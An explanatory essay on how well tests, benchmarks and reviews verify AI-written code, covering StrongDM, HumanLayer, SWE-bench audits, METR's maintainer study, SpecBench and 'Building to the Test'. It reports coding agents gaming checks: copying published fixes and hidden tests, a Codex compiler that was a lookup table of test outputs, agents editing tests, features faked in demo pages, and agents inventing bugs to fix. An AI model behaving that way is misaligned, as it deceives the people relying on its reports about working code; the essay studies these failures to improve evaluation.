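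It is also unclear how well the scenarios stay hidden from the agents. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios "drive" the agents until their work converges. If agents keep receiving results from the same scenarios, each round reveals a little about those scenarios, and the code may end up fitting them better than it fits real use. A team could guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a final check, as the benchmark SpecBench does with its hidden tests. McCarthy also shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them. In that case, independent judgment comes mainly from the people who select and correct the scenarios.

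Willison likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. The comparison is fair with regard to secrecy, but people on an outside team would also bring their own ideas of what a customer wants.

The copied services make some of the judging unnecessary. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether Dana still has access in the copy of Google Sheets. That check would have caught all eight bad runs in the example, and the model would only need to judge things like whether the message was clear. The team could also have people grade a random sample of runs and see how often they disagree with the judge. McCarthy doesn't mention doing either.

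A copy can also be wrong. For example, if the real service lets users keep access through an old sharing link and the copy has no such links, every scenario could succeed on the copy while users could still open the real payroll spreadsheet. Testing the copy against client libraries finds mistakes only in the features those libraries use.

The Stanford article also covers who is responsible for a failure. If an access system lets in the wrong person because of code nobody read, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. A customer who gets an honest answer about how the software was made might still not know how to judge it, because there is no standard for how high a satisfaction score should be.

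### What StrongDM has reported about its results

McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, doesn't report how many defects reached users, and doesn't compare the software with code that people had reviewed. Willison saw working demonstrations, which confirm that the system existed and ran but are little evidence of how often it failed.

The team has released some of its work. One program, which stores agents' conversation histories, has about 32,000 lines of public code. The team released its own coding agent as three detailed specification documents, without any code. Users are supposed to give these documents to a coding agent and have it write the program.

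*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026) is the fullest later account. It has no defect figures either, but it describes several risks. The check may test for the wrong thing, agents may learn to satisfy the harness instead of the user, and the copies may gradually stop matching the services they imitate. Chauhan doesn't rely on an agent's report that it has fixed a bug. He wants a record showing that the bug occurred before the change and not after it, and he doesn't give the agent that wrote the code access to the check.

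He also insists that agents be allowed to make no changes. He has found that an agent told to "fix the bug" when no bug exists will invent one and fix it. His example of a good first project is a pipeline that tries to reproduce a reported bug and stops with a note if it can't.

Chauhan's rules are less strict than the February ones. He likes a setup in which obvious work goes through automatically and risky work waits for a person. This doesn't contradict the ban on review, since that person might approve a plan without reading any code, but it does put people back into the process where mistakes do the most harm.

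The approach may also be too expensive for most teams. Willison calculates that McCarthy's spending rule comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and says the idea interests him far less at that price.

### HumanLayer goes back to reading

People call StrongDM's way of working "lights-off" or a "dark factory", after factories whose robots can work without lights. Dex Horthy, co-founder and chief executive of HumanLayer, tried it in the same month that StrongDM's team started. In his conference talk *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) recalls that HumanLayer eventually hit a problem its agents couldn't solve, whatever research and prompting people tried. While the site was down and users were angry, someone had to work through code that nobody had read for three months.

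Horthy adds in a podcast interview, High Leverage's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, that HumanLayer discarded its open-source code in November and December and rebuilt it from scratch because repairing everything would have been harder. Osmani (2026) writes in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that the company went about four months without reading its code.

At HumanLayer, people now do much of their work before the agent starts. They agree on what the feature should do, how the parts of the system fit together and, in some detail, which functions the code will have and how they call one another. Then the agent writes the code and people read it. Horthy estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, because the reader is checking decisions the team has already made. The team skips this planning for small changes.

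HumanLayer's product also supports this way of working, so Horthy has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His story is believable, partly because founders are usually reluctant to admit expensive mistakes. But it covers one company using the models of 2025, and he doesn't say in the talk or the interview what tests HumanLayer had at the time. We therefore can't tell whether scenarios like StrongDM's would have prevented the trouble.

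When the interviewer, Joe Ruscio, asked whether newer models had changed things, Horthy said no. He predicted that even the best models of mid-2026, if given five features a day to build for six weeks without guidance on design, would produce "a ball of spaghetti". In the talk, he admits he "cannot prove" his view that models have hardly improved at keeping code in good shape, which he attributes to a lack of good benchmarks.

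### Why Horthy blames training

Horthy thinks the problem comes from how AI companies train coding models, so better harnesses can't solve it. A company gives the model a programming problem, has it make many attempts, scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. He illustrates the scoring with a benchmark task from fastlane, an open-source program that crashed when a certain value was missing. The evaluator gives the agent the code from before the human fix, lets it attempt its own fix, discards any edits it made to test files, adds a hidden test and runs the old and new tests. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

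One attempt might add a check where the value goes missing. Another might wrap the whole function in code that silently ignores every error. Both would score 1, although the second would make later bugs much harder to find. Horthy says this kind of scoring is why agents write so many needless error handlers.

The problems caused by a bad design often appear months later, when a simple change turns out to affect twenty files. To learn from that, a training system would have to trace the extra work back to one decision among hundreds. Training on short tasks doesn't attempt this, so in Horthy's view models never learn to avoid such designs. On Dev Interrupted's panel *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), he said that every change to a program affects all later changes to it, unlike in car manufacturing, where a finished car has no effect on the next one.

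Horthy doesn't expect reviewing agents to help much, since a model that could recognize good code would presumably write it in the first place. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the agents that reviewed the Bun port caught real mistakes in the same model's code. But those were mistakes in what the code did, and Horthy is talking about design.

The argument also depends on what AI companies reward in training, which outsiders mostly can't see. Horthy infers it from public benchmarks, though he acknowledges that companies have to train on tasks separate from those benchmarks. Some newer benchmarks already include judgments of code quality. In a written version of his argument, quoted in PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, Horthy suggests revealing a specification bit by bit and testing the program after each addition. An agent that started with a poor design would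 then do worse on later tests in the same exercise. If companies can train models that way, the neglect of design is a gap in current training rather than a permanent limit.

### Measuring code over many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark along these lines, with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add two more programming languages, new kinds of search, automatic fixes, and finally three further languages. At each step the agent gets the new requirements and its own code from the step before, but never the tests. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

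Each of the 15 models failed at least one test on every problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the steps. That figure is low partly because tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make all the later steps fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the steps counting only the tests for new requirements.

The researchers also measured what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions, meaning those with more than ten independent paths. They score each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths, which grows with every "if" and loop, by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines scores 16 × 10 = 160. Four functions that each have 4 paths and 25 lines score 4 × 5 = 20 apiece, or 80 together. A program made of these five functions has an erosion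 of 160 / 240, or 67 percent.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, which also got worse less often over time. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but the instructions did not slow the decline. These results support Horthy's view that agents working without guidance make code worse, as far as a formula can measure code quality.

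The results give less support to Horthy's claim that newer models are no better. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models seem to have improved at something he thinks training neglects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

SlopCodeBench starts each program from scratch. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) instead replays the development of existing open-source projects, with tasks that depend on earlier ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) also carries an agent's changes from one round to the next. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving agents sequences of three tasks and starting each later task from either the original developers' code or the agents' own earlier changes. Agents did worse when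 building on their own changes in all ten combinations tried, and at most 24 percent of those sequences were still fully successful after the third task.

The loss was two and a half times as large when the researchers scored the whole repository as when they scored only the latest task. This suggests that agents were breaking things that had worked, a more ordinary problem than bad design. The agents couldn't see the tests from earlier tasks, and the researchers recommend letting them run those tests before they finish, so that they can repair faults soon after introducing them. CI does this, so a team with good regression tests should do better than these agents did, though the tests would not stop its functions from growing more tangled.

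Studies of real projects give a more favorable picture of agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones and made smaller changes to them. Changes to AI-generated files most often added features, whereas changes to human-written files were mostly bug fixes and documentation. But code can also stay unchanged because few people use it or because nobody understands it well enough to edit it, and the study could not rule out either explanation.

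*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on the counting method. Results also vary widely between projects. In one, people later modified 17 percent of the lines that agents had written under supervision and 93 percent of the human-written lines. In another, the figures were 73 percent and 1 percent, although the 73 percent comes from only 30 lines.

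Neither study isolates code that nobody read, so they can't settle the argument between StrongDM and HumanLayer. In both, people made most of the changes to agents' code after a project had accepted it, about 83 percent in the first study and almost nine in ten in the second, though some of those people may have had an agent's help.

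## SWE-bench: patches that pass the tests and patches maintainers accept

Neither StrongDM nor HumanLayer has shown how often its checks accepted code that a careful reader would have rejected. Researchers have studied this for bug fixes in open-source projects since well before language models could write patches.

### GenProg and the deleted checks

GenProg, an early program-repair tool, searched for bug fixes by generating many edited versions of a program that failed at least one test. It favored versions that passed more tests and accepted a version once it passed them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

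Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, ran those patches again. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. The patches had passed because the test scripts were faulty. For the image library LibTIFF, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not the image.

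That left 18 bugs with a patch that actually passed the tests. The researchers studied these patches, wrote new tests to expose the bad ones, and found correct patches for only 2 of the 18 bugs. GenProg's developers had reported 414 patches in total, of which 110 passed the tests and 5 were correct.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 only removed some of the program's behavior. For example, LibTIFF had a faulty check for numbers too large to store safely. The check wrongly went off in one test, and no test needed it to go off correctly, so GenProg removed it. This brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

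Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only remove behavior from a program. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, more than GenProg in both cases. When they gave GenProg stronger tests, it first found more bad patches and then, after another round of new tests, none. They concluded that a weak test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but not for a tool guided only by the tests.

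Coding agents are in a much better position than GenProg because they can read the bug report and make sense of the code, so we can infer little about them from GenProg's success rate of 2 in 18.

### How a fixed bug becomes a benchmark task

*SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, also uses a project's own tests to judge whether a patch is correct. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

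OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed the answer x = 0. The function should find every remainder x for which x<sup>5</sup> and 17 × 17 leave the same remainder when divided by 17, and 0 qualifies because 0<sup>5</sup> and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0.

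An agent gets this report and SymPy's old code, and the evaluator grades its attempt as in Horthy's fastlane example. The attempt must pass all of the developers' new tests, which the agent never sees, and all of the older ones, typically about 50.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. OpenAI later had software engineers screen 1,699 of them for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent.

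OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* relies on the older tests to rule out regressions, but those tests can catch regressions only in the code they run. In 60 percent of the original tasks, only one new test checks whether the agent has fixed the bug. The developers wrote that test to check their own fix, which other people on the project could also read.

### Asking the maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers to review 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues. Two maintain the machine learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the 31 that failed to check whether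 the tests rejected good patches.

The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, although the projects had merged every one years earlier. Reviewers disagree, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore treated 68 percent, rather than 100, as a perfect score.

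Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 74 percent of tasks (an invented figure) and maintainers accept them on 34 percent. METR would divide 34 by 68, the percentage of human patches that maintainers accept, to get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The test score stays at 74 percent because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment therefore narrows the gap from 40 points to 24.

Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

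The adjustment overstates the agents' performance if some of the rejected human patches had real faults. Maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90 percent of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of those rejections were over details. So METR also tried counting any patch more than 80 percent of the way there as a success. The agents' scores were still about half their test-based scores.

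Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Tests for correct output don't measure code quality. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported bug, which the tests were supposed to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't work properly. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models.

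METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. But one attempt without reviewer comments is close to what happens when a developer merges whatever passes the tests.

The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers had no CI to run, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They may have recognized some of the old human patches, which would have raised the human score. But METR also asked them not to mark patches down for lacking new tests, which helped the agents. The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results provide little evidence about large changes.

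### Newer models

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in 2025. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, but this evidence mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best at their release. METR does not appear to have repeated the study with newer models.

The closest substitute is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards, they scored 54.6 and 53.3 percent.

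These scores suggest that current models still often fall short of what maintainers ask for on hard tasks. They can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because they aren't merge rates and Cognition doesn't compare them with a score from tests alone.

### Turning a reviewer's objection into a test

Some of what maintainers ask for could become a test. A contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, wanted users to be able to leave certain extra fields out of its output. The first version worked, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public interface and would break other people's programs, and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. Tests can check both that the fields are left out and that programs written for the old interface still run.

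*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks built around requirements like this one, taken from real review comments. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. Agents using four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34 percent) violated the requirement, even though the task stated it.

That percentage would not apply to ordinary bug fixes, because the researchers chose tasks in which a natural fix could violate the requirement. They also left out comments about naming, formatting and documentation, and anything too vague to test. Their tasks show that automated checks can enforce some of what reviewers want. But a reviewer had to notice the problem with Pydantic's interface before anyone could write a test for it, and code review has other purposes besides catching such problems.

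Maintainers also merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to speed up slow code. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 improved performance by the study's criterion, while 9 had no significant benefit or made it worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix worked. Running the new tests on the old code, as SWE-bench's creators did, would have revealed the problem with the tests in minutes.

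### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak

METR assumed in its comparison that a patch which fails the tests is bad. The maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's engineers found far more unfair tests, but they examined the hardest tasks, 138 in SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries.

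In 35.5 percent of these, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote its solution. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool show the types that programmers declare in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their fix. That name isn't in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

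In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the task didn't mention. SymPy's missing zero is one example. The developers fixed three issues in one pull request, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

With other faults included, 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious problems, or about 16 percent of all tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

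SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

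An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent.

The engineers considered weak tests, which let an incomplete solution pass, the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents found them in 4.1 percent. By either count, correct work could fail in roughly another quarter of the benchmark because the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. Overly strict tests were the most common fault, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in the audit that specified a single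 space where the hidden test required two.

An earlier audit, by contrast, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, describes a check of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. One task for the forum software NodeBB requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task has tests that expect the wrong answer because the developers didn't fix their own mistake until later. A reader who had audited the whole benchmark estimated in a comment that ambiguities and narrow tests made 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

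Weak tests may be harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a bad patch that passes looks like a success, while a good patch that fails gives someone a reason to investigate. OpenAI's audit drew partly on records of failed attempts, so it would tend to find strict tests more easily. Weak tests are also more dangerous for a team that merges code without reading it. An overly strict test stops the change unless the agent alters the test, as some agents did in the benchmark ImpossibleBench.

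Strict tests can badly distort measurements of agents, though. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, the benchmark that replays the development of open-source projects. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, a test depends on a name or file path that the agent cannot know. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the models. Ding found almost no such tests in benchmarks whose creators had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

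Models that judge patches by reading them, instead of running tests, also make mistakes. Faros built one and compared its scores with the test results on about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 152 cases, the model gave a high score to a patch that had failed the tests. About 23 percent of these patches were valid solutions that differed from the official one, so the tests had wrongly rejected them. But in 21 percent, the model had missed defects such as broken imports or placeholder code, which running the tests exposed at once.

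### Agents that look up the answer

An agent can also pass the tests by finding the published fix. SWE-bench's bugs come from public projects, so the solutions are online. Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, used a model to review the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's Naman Jain reports that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

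Usually the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9 percent of all runs, it searched the project's version history, which in Cursor's copy of the benchmark still included changes made after the bug. One agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

Cursor then closed off both routes by deleting the project's history before each run and blocking internet access, except for downloading software packages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after these changes, including on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering other programming languages.

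| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Closed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
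| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 |

Opus 4.8 scores almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual with open access, but only 6 points higher with access closed. Closing access generally lowered the scores of OpenAI's models less than those of the newest Claude models.

Opus 4.8 evidently could have fixed many of the bugs it looked up. It retrieved the fix on about 55 percent of all SWE-bench Pro tasks (63 percent of 87.1), yet closing access lowered its score by only 14 points. Some of that drop may come from blocking ordinary uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

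Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and prefers its own benchmark, which uses private code. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, which makes the result easier to believe. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their copies of the projects. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the history.

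A copied fix may well be good code, since the project's maintainers have already accepted it. But a score that includes copying overstates how well an agent would fix a new bug in a company's private program, where there is no published fix to find. Cursor discovered the copying by examining what the agents did before they wrote their patches, because reading the patches alone would not have revealed it.

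## SpecBench: tests the agent can see and tests it cannot

On SWE-bench, agents never see the tests that decide whether a patch passes, but developers who leave code unread usually let the agent run most or all of the tests so that it can use the failures to work out what to fix. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable a high score on such visible tests is by showing agents some of a program's tests, hiding the rest, and comparing the scores on the two sets.

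The benchmark consists of 30 programs for agents to build. Each has a reference version that passes every test, so a perfect score is possible. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions and an average of 59 visible tests. An average of 93 more tests are hidden. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. According to the specification, people will use the features together.

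### A database whose features fail together

In an invented example, a small database has two tables. One lists employees with their department numbers, and the other lists departments with their numbers and names. The agent writes a separate function for each of three commands. SELECT picks out columns, JOIN matches rows from two tables, and GROUP BY collects rows that share a value so that the database can count them. All three work in the visible tests, where SELECT lists the employees' names, JOIN puts a department name next to each employee, and GROUP BY counts employees by department number.

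A hidden test then counts the employees in each department by name:

`SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*) FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id GROUP BY departments.name`

The GROUP BY function looks for the department's name in the employees table, the only table it had to search in the visible tests. The name isn't there, so the query fails. To fix this, the agent would have to make the three functions share a record of which columns are available at each step.

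Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. If this database passes all 12 visible tests but only 4 of 10 hidden ones, the gap is 100 − 40 = 60 points. The researchers found this kind of fault in a real run, where a database passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones.

A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not mean that a program is good. Anyone deciding whether to release a program should look at the hidden score itself.

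### Larger programs, stronger models and longer searches

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several Chinese models, in about 2,000 runs. Every agent scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

For programs whose reference version has fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test but failed every hidden one.

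Zhao and colleagues also report that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. If that gap were 15 points at 3,000 lines, it would be about 42 points at 30,000. The typical gap may grow more slowly. Size is also a poor predictor of the gap, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

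Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though the researchers measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects and a crude guide to programming ability. Claude Code still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. These models are now several versions old, and current ones should do better if the trend has continued.

Giving agents more time did not reliably help. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve the code and selected which version to continue from. The researchers tried three selection methods, including AIDE, which some of them had helped develop. None of the three methods closed the gap, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

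The team had seen something similar in an earlier study, in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents could time each piece of code by itself, while a hidden test timed the training of a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a speedup in the agents' own timing but not in the hidden test rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

### The compiler that was a lookup table

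The clearest case of cheating came from Codex on the C compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, which was already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program it received, looked up the hash in the table, and produced code that printed the saved output. The compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

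Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. AIDE dropped it in favor of the table, which passed more of the visible tests. A developer who accepted whichever version passed the most tests would have made the same choice.

Almost any independent check would have exposed the table. A programmer who opened the file would have found stored answers and no code that could read C, and a new test program would have failed.

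### Cheating or ordinary bugs

Zhao and colleagues call every gap reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so an agent that had built what the specification describes would pass both sets. By that argument, a gap shows that the program is incomplete, but not that the agent exploited the tests. Someone honestly trying to write a database could also forget that GROUP BY has to work after a JOIN.

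Tests that combine features are also harder to pass. If each feature independently works 90 percent of the time, tests of single features pass 90 percent of the time and tests that need three features pass about 73 percent (0.9<sup>3</sup>), a 17-point gap without any cheating. The researchers write that the database failure was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare.

They also tried the Claude C compiler, which Carlini's agents had developed against GCC's torture tests, not for SpecBench. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, although about half of the hidden tests came from the torture tests. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it failed to reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because the agents had worked toward a test suite that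 contained only valid programs. A simpler explanation is that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs and the agents had neglected this, as human programmers might have.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, note that ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so they look for specific signs of cheating in the code, such as values copied from the visible tests or functions that always return a fixed answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists another sign, code that behaves differently when it recognizes a test's file name or sample input. The lookup table shows such signs, but the database with three separate functions does not.

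Training can make these signs much more common. Khalifa and colleagues gave a small coding model a set of short Python exercises and found the signs in 4 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After they trained the model on a different task that rewarded passing tests by any means, the figure was 41 percent.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to have agents build the same program with and without access to the visible tests. If the database fails on combined queries equally often in both cases, seeing the tests did not cause the failures. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compares models in this way and shows that seeing tests can make a program worse. One model wrote a correct program when it saw only some of the tests but a faulty one when it saw them all, because it copied a data structure from one of the tests.

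Code that passes visible tests can also fail hidden ones when nobody has adjusted it to the visible tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write bug fixes and, separately, tests based on the same bug reports. Of 229 fixes that passed these tests at the first attempt, 50 (21.8 percent) failed the project's own hidden tests. When the model revised other fixes in response to test failures, 22 more passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. The higher failure rate doesn't prove that the feedback did harm, because the model had already failed to fix these bugs once.

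In a related experiment, SpecBench added combined tests to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once a visible test exposed the problem. (The database has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points.) But the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gaps for several other programs barely changed. The agents were probably unable to do those tasks, even with the added tests.

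A hidden test can also be wrong, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Pro. SpecBench's reference versions prove that each test can be passed, but a test might still reject a different program that is equally correct.

A failed query affects the user in the same way whether the agent cheated or made a mistake, but the difference matters to the team that has to fix the program. An honest agent will usually repair a bug when it sees a failing test, whereas a cheating agent would add another entry to the lookup table. Hidden tests are not very good at telling cheating from error. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added little to the detection of reward hacking, while a model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases.

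### "Building to the Test"

Hidden tests run a program and check what it does, so they can miss that an agent has built the wrong kind of thing. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes agents that delivered the wrong thing in this way. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, gave the company's coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, a table component for web pages, written for React. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and navigate with the keyboard. The agents had to rebuild it for Angular, another framework for web interfaces, as a library that programmers could reuse in many applications. The instructions explicitly ruled out a single demonstration page.

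A checker with 222 tests operated the table in a browser. It needed a demonstration page because a library does nothing until a page uses it. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 three times each under three conditions, for 18 runs in all. In one condition, the agents had no checker. In another, they could run it but were told to treat it as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could run it without that warning. The checker showed the agents each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test code.

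The table gives the number of tests passed in each run. An asterisk marks a run in which at least one of four main functions (sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation) worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration page. The library's own version was missing or unused.

| Access to the checker | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
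| With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221*, 222*, 161 |
| Without the warning | 222, 222*, 222* | 222*, 221*, 221* |

Without the checker, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With it, they nearly always got a perfect or almost perfect score, but in seven of the twelve runs part of the library was missing or did nothing. The run that scored 161 was an exception, but it fits this pattern because GPT-5.5 never ran the checker and delivered a real library.

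Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling functions in the libraries and rerunning the tests. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Disabling it in one of Claude's working libraries made 12 of the 29 fail.

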